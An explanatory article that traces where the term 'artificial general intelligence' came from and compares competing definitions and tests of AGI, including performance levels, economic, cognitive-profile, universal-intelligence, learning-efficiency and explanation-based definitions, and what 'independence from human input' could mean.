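# Artificial general intelligence defined as machines that reason and create independently of human input

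## What does this definition of AGI say, and where does it come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine whose intelligence is not confined to set tasks. A chess engine that beats every human player but can do nothing else is not AGI, and neither is a program that only translates. Beyond that, definitions differ in what they measure, from the breadth of a machine's mental skills to the share of paid work it can do. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional body, treats AGI as a research goal and notes that there is no agreed test for whether a system has reached it.

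One common description of AGI is a machine that can reason and create independently of human input. This wording has no particular source, but popular explainers use similar language. TechTarget's *Artificial general intelligence* describes AGI as adapting to new situations "without direct training or human guidance", and edX's *What is artificial general intelligence?* describes it as making decisions independently, without rules.

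In this definition, to reason is to get from information one already has to a conclusion, by steps that support it. To create is to produce something new that is also worth having, and people have doubted that machines can do this since Ada Lovelace wrote about the first design for a computer. "Independently of human input" means without relying on what people contribute. Read broadly, that includes anything people contribute to a machine's result: the training data, the design, the goal, guidance during the task, the tools, and the checking or selection of what comes out.

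A machine can meet one part of this definition without meeting the others. A chatbot asked to prove that there is no largest prime number can give a correct proof without help. But Euclid's argument is in countless textbooks, and a model trained on them may have reproduced it from memory. The machine worked independently but created nothing, and we can't tell whether it reasoned. If the request is instead a routine exercise that nobody has set in quite that form, the model has to reason through the steps, but it still creates nothing, because the method is standard and the result is of no interest.

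Creation without much reasoning is possible too. A model might generate ten thousand attempts at an unsolved problem, nearly all of them nonsense, but one containing an idea that no mathematician had tried. If a mathematician reads through the attempts and picks out that one, the model has produced the idea but relied on a person to recognize that it was good. A model might also settle an open problem overnight with nobody watching, and a proof-checking program might confirm every line. That model would be autonomous in the sense that nobody directed, corrected or approved its steps. But unless some kinds of input don't count, it would not be independent of human input, because a person chose the problem, people wrote the checker, and the mathematics in the training data was human work.

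### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races that Gubrud wrote in 1997 for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He argued that factories able to copy themselves, or armies run by advanced AI, would make a confrontation between equal powers unstable. His definition covers systems at least as complex and as fast as a human brain that can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and take the place of a human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. They need not be conscious or resemble a brain.

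Gubrud's definition includes reasoning but does not mention creating. Gubrud expected a fully automated war machine that could be "ordered into action without delay or resistance". It would need no operators, but a person would still give the order. In the terms above, its independence is autonomy with a human goal.

The term then went largely unnoticed until it was coined again independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel (2011) recalled that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI, provisionally titled "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used, implied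 that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only years later.

This is one man's memory of events nine years earlier, and some details are wrong. He gives 2005 as the book's publication date, but the publisher's page for the volume that Goertzel edited with Pennachin lists the hardcover for 30 November 2006, with a 2007 copyright. The same page describes the editors as "christening" a body of work that had no name before, which overlooks Gubrud's earlier use of the term. But the abstract of a chapter by Voss (2002), dated August of that year, supports the core of the story. It announces a forthcoming book called *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, which combines the rejected title with the new phrase. Voss wanted a system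 that could acquire a very wide range of knowledge and skills autonomously and improve its own abilities through self-directed learning, so the independence he described was in how the system learned.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the name caught on because some researchers wanted to return to the field's original goal. They felt that successes such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had narrowed the field to single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative because it sorted colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time. Both accounts can be true, and in both the term identified a group of researchers before it identified a measurable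 property. Wang (2007) says in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction that Wang still updates, that the roughly 40 people at the group's first workshop in 2006 had no consensus on what AGI was or how to reach it.

The book's own description of AGI is the closest early match to this definition. As the Turkish broadcaster TRT World quotes it, AGI means systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", able to solve many kinds of complex problem in many settings, and able to learn to handle others that they "didn't know about at the time of their creation". The first phrase covers much of what "independently" means. The last is more useful because it specifies a point in time, the system's creation. If a problem was unknown at that point, the builders cannot have put the answer in, and the system must have reached it by learning something since.

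That means independence from what the builders foresaw, which is much weaker than independence from people. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel want a program that "controls itself autonomously", but they also want it to learn from its environment, from other intelligent systems and from teachers. The chapter mentions creativity mostly when criticising other projects. It faults one for having no programme aimed at "autonomous, creative interactive intelligence", and repeats the criticism that another, a model of human psychology called ACT-R, has no adequate machinery for large-scale creative thought. By 2007, then, writers on AGI were already discussing reasoning, creativity and autonomy, but neither Gubrud nor Pennachin and Goertzel required a machine to do without human input.

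### How people contribute to what a model produces

Pennachin and Goertzel faulted Cyc, a project that began in the mid-1980s, for its lack of creative ambition. Cyc's staff typed common-sense knowledge into a database, statement by statement, in a formal logic. People contribute at least as much to the systems that some now call AGI, but their input is harder to trace.

To build a large language model (LLM), engineers choose a fixed pattern of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers and gather an enormous body of text, most of it written by people for other purposes. A training program then runs passages through the model. At each point the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next, and the program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next one more probable. After many repetitions, the model continues text well. Musser explains in *AI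 labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 report, that this simple training achieves so much because predicting the next word takes both grammar and considerable knowledge of the world. For example, knowing the mathematics helps in predicting how a proof continues.

Further training usually follows. People write example answers, mark the better of two outputs, or set problems whose solutions a program can check, and the training adjusts the model's numbers again towards whatever scored well. Human judgement shapes the model a second time here, by setting the standard for a good answer.

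This makes the date in the 2007 description harder to apply. Cyc's staff had read what they typed in, but nobody has read all of an LLM's training text, so a problem can be unknown to the builders even though its solution is in the data. Contamination is the presence, in a model's training data or surroundings, of the answers that a test is meant to make it work out. The amount of borrowed text also bothers some of the people who popularised the term AGI. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet, and should learn much better than people do from much less reading. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google disagrees with him, mainly about whether the amount of text matters. He thinks a model that has mastered language is general enough because it can take on an open-ended set of requests.

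After training, someone gives the model a task by writing a prompt. The model writes its reply one word at a time, and each word depends on the prompt and the reply so far. Prompts vary widely in how much of the answer they contain. "Prove that there is no largest prime" states a goal. "Prove it by supposing that the list of primes ends, multiplying them all together and adding one" supplies the only real idea in the proof, and the model fills in the rest. A reader who sees only the finished proof could not tell which prompt produced it.

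The last layer is the harness, the software around a model that feeds it information, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. By itself an LLM only emits text. If that text contains code, the harness can run it, return the result to the model and let the model continue, repeating this cycle for hours. A speaker at the World Science Festival described the harness as classical programming, made of loops, conditionals and Python interpreters, and credited it and similar additions with most of the progress of the last couple of years. The speaker was arguing against the idea that size alone is enough, and the share is hard to check, but the harness can matter a lot. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to infer the goal.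 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation that evaluated it, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

The adapter could be considered part of the machine's design, like the pattern of arithmetic inside the model, or a tool that people gave the machine. The description of AGI doesn't specify which, and any judgment about "independently" depends on the answer. IEEE relays an argument that people contribute even more, because current systems rely on them to formulate the problem, choose the architecture and prepare the training data. All of this happens before the model produces its first word, so watching the model at work won't reveal it.

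### Turning the description into a test

Operationalising a concept means turning it into a procedure for testing whether it applies. A school nurse who sends home every child with a temperature above 38 °C has operationalised "has an infection". The rule is quick to apply, and two nurses will get the same answer. But a healthy child who has just been running in the sun may have a high temperature, and an infected child may have no fever.

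A test of machine intelligence can pass a system that lacks the property it tests for, or fail one that has it. Someone who declines to name a test avoids both errors but says nothing that anyone could check. AGI Society makes this complaint about the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI, who spoke of AGI as having arrived in September 2026 but gave no definition, test or threshold.

School and professional exams are prone to the first error. Mitchell argues in Scientific American that they can't distinguish a model that regurgitates its training data from one with flexible ability. Passing the bar exam is decent evidence of a person's wider competence, because few people could pass it by memorisation alone. It is weaker evidence for a machine whose training data includes most of the published past papers.

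The Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation, shows the second error. Pennachin and Goertzel call it sufficient for AGI but not necessary. A program without a body could hardly talk convincingly about having the flu, but they argue that this failure would reveal little about its intelligence, since people would do just as badly at imitating a pocket calculator. Others deny that the test is sufficient. In his Chinese Room argument, John Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese but answers written Chinese questions perfectly by following a rulebook, and concludes that right answers do not show understanding. In *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, Briggs quotes the philosopher Edward Feser's more general objection that the Turing test addresses what would lead us to judge a machine intelligent but not what would make it intelligent.

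If Feser is right, no test of behaviour can completely rule out the first error. That seems a fair point about certainty, but testing still seems worthwhile because it can rule out particular shortcuts. Someone who suspects that the proof came from a textbook can set a problem that is in no textbook, and someone who suspects that a mathematician did the selecting can count the discarded attempts.

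The harder problem is that preventing one error tends to make the other more likely. A harness that discards a model's intermediate work may fail a capable system, while one that does some of the reasoning for the model may pass an incapable system. Astra's two scores alone do not show which happened. The proof test has the same problem. A machine can pass by reciting a known proof if the task is to prove that there is no largest prime. But if the task is to prove something new with no human contribution of any kind, every living mathematician fails, since all of them had teachers and most got their problems from someone else.

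## What do the competing definitions of AGI measure?

Most published definitions of AGI don't require independence from people, a requirement that every living mathematician would fail. Some compare a machine's results with people's, or count the paid work it could take over. Others measure its mental abilities one by one, the rewards it can collect in unfamiliar surroundings, or how little it needs in order to learn. One school of thought defines AGI by the ability to make explanations, which comes closest to requiring that a machine create.

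### Performance compared with people

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed a grid. One co-author, Shane Legg, had suggested the name AGI two decades before.

The rows of the grid measure performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. An "Emerging" system matches an unskilled person or does somewhat better. A "Competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one beats everybody. The two columns, narrow and general, measure generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level.

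Morris and colleagues rate Deep Blue as narrow and Exceptional, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow and Superhuman. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT as general but only Emerging. It wrote short essays and simple code at a Competent level, but a general system's rating depends on its performance across most cognitive tasks, and ChatGPT was weak at mathematics and factual accuracy. Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig had argued that year that such models were already general enough to be AGI. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough when the answers are unreliable.

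The grid rates only a system's results, so a model that recites Euclid's proof from memory earns the same credit as one that works it out. Morris and colleagues chose this deliberately, because anyone can check an answer but there is no agreed method for finding out whether a machine thinks or understands. They partly make up for it by requiring a general system to learn new skills and by wanting testers to keep adding new tasks, which a system that can only recite would eventually fail.

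The grid does not require independence either. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, so a system could be AGI while a person directed its every step. They even list knowing when to ask for help among the abilities a general system needs. Anyone who took "independently of human input" literally would mark a machine down for asking. Morris and colleagues seem to be right here, because we don't consider a surgeon less intelligent for consulting a colleague. Their paper mentions creativity only in a list of things a future test might measure.

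An AI system's results can depend heavily on the user's skill. "Levels of AGI" rates DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert because it drew better than most people can. In practice, according to the paper, it may have been only Competent, since most users couldn't write prompts that brought out its best work, and skilled prompt writers were selling theirs online. Some of the Expert performance came from those writers, and the paper's grid of levels has no way to separate their contribution from the system's.

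The grid is also unfinished. Morris and colleagues do not specify the tasks or the share of them that a system must pass, though they expect that share to be very high but below 100%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) offer five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, explains that they objected to classifying systems as only narrow or general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that there is no procedure for revising the grid's levels or choosing the tests, which leaves those decisions to the laboratory that wrote the levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, acknowledges that existing efforts neither cover all of human cognition nor compare machines with people robustly.

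A defender can answer that an unfinished scale is still useful for refuting claims. To show that a system is not AGI at some level, a critic only needs to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, even if nobody agrees on the full list of tasks. Confirming that a system has reached a level is much harder and depends on the missing list.

### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unlike the grid, this definition makes autonomy a condition. But a system could meet that condition even if it learned its job from human records and started work at a customer's request. The Charter therefore requires much less than independence from human input, and it gives no way to measure whether a system is "highly" autonomous.

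Under the Charter's definition, creating things matters only as far as people pay for it. Suppose routine office work made up 60% of the value of a country's work, and research, design and the arts made up the rest. A machine that did all the office work better than people would meet the definition without creating anything, though it would have to create a good deal if the proportions were reversed.

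Morris and colleagues see two merits in this definition. It ignores how the machine gets its results, and it suggests money as a unit of measurement. They also doubt that money captures all of intelligence. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence have no clear price, although the market may reward them indirectly, for instance when an imaginative writer sells a film. Law or ethics may also keep a capable machine out of a job. If AGI required actual earnings, a ban on machine doctors would lower the machines' measured intelligence without changing their abilities. The Charter's word "outperform" allows a defender to reply that the definition requires ability, not earnings. That reading seems right, but it means wages and output figures are not enough to establish AGI, and someone has to test the machine on the work.

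Prices also change when machines take over a job. If software makes translation almost free, translation becomes a smaller share of valuable work, so the software's ability to translate counts for less. A defender of the definition could avoid this by using the occupations and wages from a fixed date, but the Charter doesn't do so. It also doesn't specify whether "most" refers to hours, jobs or pay.

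Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed an economic test that avoids these ambiguities: whether an AI system can turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. The result is easy to judge, and the system would need considerable autonomy to succeed. But Morris and colleagues find the test narrower than the Charter's definition and worry about building machines that pursue profit alone.

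The Charter's threshold corresponds to Exceptional AGI on their grid, the 99th percentile. Legg helped popularise an older description of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, which corresponds to Competent AGI, the 50th percentile. Two people using these different definitions can therefore agree on everything a machine has done and still disagree about whether it is AGI. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April put less weight on AGI than the Charter did.

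### A profile of mental abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI in cognitive rather than economic terms, as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They base their score for this on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed the theory over more than a century by giving people many different tests and using statistics to find which scores rise and fall together.

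Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from the theory and make each worth 10%. A system that scores 100% is AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
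| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These figures date from October 2025 and cover no model released since. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can score a newer model by hand. Having no fixed questions makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact test, but two scorers who choose different questions may get different totals.

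The most striking results are the zeros for memory storage, the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it. GPT-5 scored zero here despite full marks in mathematics. A trained LLM can use what is in its prompt, but the conversation ordinarily doesn't change the model itself.

The profile scores reasoning separately. "On-the-spot reasoning" covers new problems that learned habits alone can't solve, such as working out an unstated rule from feedback. This is close to the reasoning meant when AGI is described as a machine that reasons and creates, but it makes up only a tenth of the score. Creation makes up less than that. The profile includes thinking of many ideas quickly, or of several solutions to a practical problem, under memory retrieval. It also includes making images and short videos. None of these tasks requires an idea that nobody has had before. The profile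 doesn't measure independence, since a person sets every task and judges the answer.

Adding up ability scores can give a false impression of how close a system is to AGI. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage would score 90%, yet it would forget by the next day what its colleagues had taught it. It would not count as AGI, because the definition requires 100%, but readers naturally take 90% to mean "nearly there", and the method doesn't ensure that the last tenth is as easy to gain as the first. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, not because anyone had shown that hearing and reasoning are equally important.

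Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, raised an older objection to giving machines tests designed for people. They were responding to an earlier proposal to call a machine intelligent if it excels at all established tests of human intelligence. Using such tests assumes that the test-taker isn't a bundle of special-purpose programs, each written for one type of IQ question. That assumption is safe for humans, and even for apes, but a programmer could build such a bundle, and it would be almost useless at anything else. A defender of the ten abilities can reply that as the set of tasks grows larger and more varied, a bundle that passes them all differs less from the versatility the tests are meant to detect. This reply is reasonable as long as the testers keep changing the questions.

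### Goals reached in many environments

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that owed nothing to human tests. They collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned each part of the sentence into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The letter π stands for the agent, the machine under test, represented as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action or the probability of each possible action. The letter μ stands for an environment, such as a game, a maze or a market. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1. The agent isn't told its goal, which is whatever brings reward.

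V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter had to decide how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another spends 80 turns exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. To avoid choosing a cut-off, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The relative value of early and late rewards is then built into each environment.

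The Σ in the formula adds up the results over a set of environments. Legg and Hutter include every environment with limited reward whose behaviour a computer program could describe, even if that behaviour is partly random. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. How much each one counts depends on K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment to a fixed computer, which they call the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself.

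The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of K(μ), so it favours simple environments. This follows Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the facts is the best bet. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but gives 58 next. IQ tests treat 10 as the correct answer, and Legg and Hutter want agents that would also choose it.

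If the shortest description of one environment takes 3 bits and that of another takes 10, the formula weights them 1/8 and 1/1024, so the simpler one counts 128 times as much. An agent that collects half the available reward in each environment scores 0.5/8 + 0.5/1024, or about 0.063. A specialist that collects all the reward in the 10-bit environment and none in the 3-bit one scores 1/1024, or about 0.001, less than a sixtieth as much. Long descriptions greatly outnumber short ones, though, so complex environments can still together make up a meaningful part of the total score.

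Deep Blue is such a specialist. It earns nearly all the available reward in chess and almost none elsewhere, and chess takes many more than 10 bits to describe. Legg and Hutter conclude that it scores lower than a very basic learning program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible score by construction. It considers every computable environment it could be in, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with events so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

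Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K in general. A researcher who finds a 10-bit program that describes an environment has shown that its K is at most 10. To show that K is exactly 10, the researcher would also have to rule out every shorter program. There are only 1,022 strings of one to nine binary digits, but some may keep running without producing anything. Such a program might never stop, or it might be about to finish and describe the environment in 9 bits, which would double the environment's weight. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will stop, so there is no general method for ruling out the shorter ones.

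Legg and Hutter answer that a definition need not be a test. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing a certain set of checks, someone could have constructed a regular sequence that passed them all. They prefer to define the concept cleanly and accept that every test of it will be imperfect. In practice, a tester would sample some environments and replace K with a measure that also accounts for running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) attempted this because the original formula is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the formula still gives a measure of intelligence if the tester restricts it to a smaller class of environments. But choosing that class reintroduces the judgement that Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid.

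Some of that judgement was already present in Legg and Hutter's original measure, which depends on the choice of a reference machine. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe on one machine may take 20 on another, and this can reverse the ranking of two agents. The two description lengths never differ by more than the length of a program that translates between the machines, and Legg and Hutter expect the choice to matter little for very capable agents. They admit they have no elegant way of making it.

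To score highly on Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent has to adapt to new environments without people's help. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. The formula doesn't otherwise restrict human input. The rewards come from outside the agent, and it makes no difference what is inside, which Legg and Hutter say could even be a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. The agent doesn't have to create anything either, though an environment could reward it for doing so.

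In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) objects that much intelligent behaviour, such as that of programs that generate pictures, has no clear goal, environment or reward. A defender of reward-based definitions could treat a satisfied customer as the reward, but that adds something the program itself doesn't have. Ng instead defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to produce more examples of it. If judges can't distinguish ChatGPT's imitations of Studio Ghibli's films from real frames, ChatGPT counts as intelligent with respect to that style. This definition focuses on producing things, but a perfect imitation satisfies it, so a program can meet it without being creative.

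### Learning from little

The formula also doesn't measure how an agent acquired its ability, so an agent whose builders put the answers in can score as well as one that found them. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) focuses on this problem. It treats skill as a product of intelligence and defines intelligence itself as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

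Two programs might learn an unfamiliar board game until each can beat four out of five club players, one after 50 practice games and the other after 5 million. They have the same skill, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. Its lead would shrink if its programmers had written in the best opening moves, which count as prior knowledge, or if the club players kept to positions it had seen in practice. The second case reduces what Chollet calls generalisation difficulty, which is how far a new task differs from what the system has already met. The measure covers a stated range of tasks, because a system may learn games fast and languages slowly.

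Of these definitions, Chollet's deals most directly with human input. It allows training data and built-in knowledge but discounts the skill that comes from them, so a machine gets credit only for what it adds. That seems more workable than demanding complete independence. It also makes Bach's complaint about how much text LLMs need more precise. However, the definition covers only input that arrives before or during learning, so a person can set the task and check the result without affecting the measure. It also doesn't require a machine to create anything, because a fast learner may master only what others already know.

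Chollet's accounting is difficult in practice. A tester can count practice games, but nobody has read all the text that gives an LLM its prior knowledge. Chollet proposes comparing systems with people on tasks that draw on a similar, limited stock of knowledge, an idea he applied in the ARC-AGI puzzles.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Ng imagines an LLM whose weights are permanently frozen. It can't learn, but it still solves problems correctly, and he would call it intelligent in that field. The same goes for an ageing surgeon who learns slowly but operates superbly. For general intelligence, though, Chollet's emphasis on learning seems right. Nobody can prepare a system for every possible task, so a system that can't learn is limited to what its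 makers foresaw. For the same reason, Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality.

### Making explanations

The physicist David Deutsch holds that general intelligence is the ability to create explanations, which takes more than learning a skill. Following this view, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) defines AGI as "a system capable of the unbounded creation and improvement of explanatory knowledge". This is the scholarly definition closest to the requirement that a machine create, and it specifies what the machine must create.

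An explanation in this sense accounts for what we see through something we don't see, and its details are hard to change without spoiling it. Saying that dough rises because a spirit lifts it explains nothing, since any other spirit would do equally well. If the cause is yeast that digests sugar and gives off gas, every detail matters. It follows that dough without living yeast will stay flat, which a baker can check. Thomas requires explanatory knowledge to support such predictions about what would happen if someone intervened, and to come from a cycle in which the system guesses, criticises the guess and corrects its errors.

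Several things that look intelligent don't qualify. A pocket calculator contains knowledge but never learns. Evolution has produced much knowledge about survival and stored it in DNA, but none of it is explanatory. In Thomas's terms, current AI systems have high competence because they can use explanations, but low intelligence because they create few or none.

The definition also includes independence. Thomas argues that creation can be unbounded only if the system can write, change and delete its own objectives. This goes beyond the Charter, whose autonomous worker may take its goals from an employer. The system may still use human input, building on what people have written as scientists do, because Thomas counts improving and combining existing explanations as creation if the result has new consequences.

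His argument that LLMs fall short has two parts. First, training only adjusts numbers within a fixed design. The possible settings of those numbers make up a fixed family of models, which only engineers can enlarge, for example by adding a new kind of memory. If a better theory lies outside the family, no amount of training will reach it. This part isn't convincing by itself, because people have written thousands of new theories with the same alphabet, and an LLM might likewise write down a new theory without any change to its design. The second part is stronger. A model in use normally keeps no lasting record of its mistakes, so it can't keep improving an explanation through criticism unless something outside the model stores the results. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage because of this same weakness.

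The word "unbounded" makes the definition hard to test. A machine that produces ten thousand good explanations may still be unable to produce another. Thomas accepts that no test can be definitive and suggests a varied set of tests, designed using some theory of how the particular machine works. He could add that we attribute general intelligence to people on no better evidence, since nobody has seen a person create without limit.

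### Which people, and which tasks?

Most of these definitions compare machines with people, but Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that the comparison has no fixed meaning. People differ in talent, culture, education and access to tools. Nobody has drawn up an official list of human tasks or settled how to combine abilities into one level. The published definitions use different reference points, such as a median skilled adult for Competent AGI and a well-educated adult for Hendrycks and colleagues. One definition collected in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires a machine to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

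Majumdar adds that choosing a typical person wouldn't help, because people aren't general either. They do well at what their surroundings have prepared them for and fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is easy for a machine. He concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and can't define anything. In his view, a claim that a machine is AGI has no definite meaning until it specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and what resources the machine may use. His own nine conditions require a machine to pursue a goal autonomously, but they don't require it to create anything.

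He supports this with theorems. The simplest shows that changing the mix of tasks can change whether a machine counts as AGI. If AGI requires success on 95% of tasks, a machine that succeeds on every task in the current mix qualifies. If 6% of the mix is then replaced with a task the machine always fails, its score drops to 94% and it no longer qualifies. Majumdar overstates his proof when he describes such shifts as arbitrarily small. A 4% change would leave this machine at 96%, still above the threshold. Very small changes affect the result only for a machine that was already close to the threshold. His main point still holds, because nobody can say whether a machine passes without knowing the mix.

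This problem is more serious for some definitions than for others. Morris and colleagues themselves ask "what tasks?" and "which people?" They leave the first question open and answer the second by comparing a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A defender of the Charter can say that both questions can be answered from the labour market, which shows which tasks people pay for and who now does them, although the answers vary between countries and years.

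Hendrycks and colleagues give the most explicit list of tasks, but it reflects a particular education. Their sample questions cover the Congress of Vienna, the American civil rights movement and English usage. Thomas points out that prehistoric humans certainly had general intelligence, yet they would score nothing for reading and writing. A defender of the test can accept this, because science often works with agreed conventions, and a test based on one kind of education can still track progress as long as nobody mistakes it for a measure of intelligence in general.

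The other definitions depend less on comparison with people. Legg and Hutter do not use it, and they suspect that humans might not score especially well because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. They instead use a complete mix of tasks weighted by simplicity, as Majumdar asks. However, the mix varies with the reference machine. Chollet also anticipates the objection by defining intelligence relative to a stated range of tasks. He recommends the human range because it is the one we care about, not because it is universal.

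Thomas tries to avoid the objection. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory, and he thinks any two general intelligences could likewise reach each other's explanations, however different their talents. If he is right, generality doesn't depend on a list of tasks. But this is an analogy, and no one has proved that Turing's result about computers extends to minds. Majumdar would also point out that an unlimited class of problems includes some that no program can solve.

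| Definition | What counts as the achievement | Independence required? | Creation required? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Results on most cognitive tasks, compared with skilled adults | No; autonomy has its own scale | No | Which tasks, and how many |
| Charter (OpenAI) | Outperforming people at most valuable work | Yes, as autonomy on the job | Only where people pay for it | How to measure "most" and "highly" |
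| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | The mental abilities of a well-educated adult | No | Barely; some credit for fluency of ideas | Why the weights are equal |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Reward across all computable environments | Only from builders' later adjustments | No | How to compute it; which reference machine |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | New skill gained from little knowledge and experience | Partly; built-in knowledge and training lower the score | No | How to measure what a system already knew |
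| Explanatory knowledge (Deutsch; Thomas) | Creating and improving explanations without limit | Yes, including its own objectives | Yes | How any test could show "without limit" |

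## What can "independently of human input" mean?

OpenAI's Charter and Thomas's definition both require AGI to be independent, but they differ on which human contributions a machine can receive and still count as independent.

Those contributions fall into six kinds: training data, design, the goal, guidance during the task, tools (including the harness), and the checking or selection of results. Ruling out each one gives "independent" a different meaning. The list is a convenience rather than a published standard, and it roughly follows the life of a system.

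### Six kinds of human input

If human input includes training data, an independent machine is one that has learned nothing from human records. DeepMind's AlphaZero came close to this in 2017, when it became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. But people had invented chess and programmed in its rules, and AlphaZero could only play board games. A general machine under the same restriction would have to work out language, arithmetic and the boiling point of water for itself, so no LLM could qualify. A milder version allows training data as long as it doesn't contain the answer, so applying it means checking the data for contamination.

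Ruling out design is harder still. "Artificial" means that people made the machine, so a machine that owed nothing to human design wouldn't be artificial. The requirement makes more sense if it means that the machine must design its later versions without engineers. Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, a survey whose questions David Wood compiled, includes a similar condition in its definition. An AGI must, "unaided", be at least as good as people at working out how to improve its own capabilities. A machine that people designed can meet that condition, because it concerns what the machine can do once it exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* places agents that build and train new models in a future year marked only "20XX". Even the models those agents built would descend from a human design, so the human input would become more remote but wouldn't disappear.

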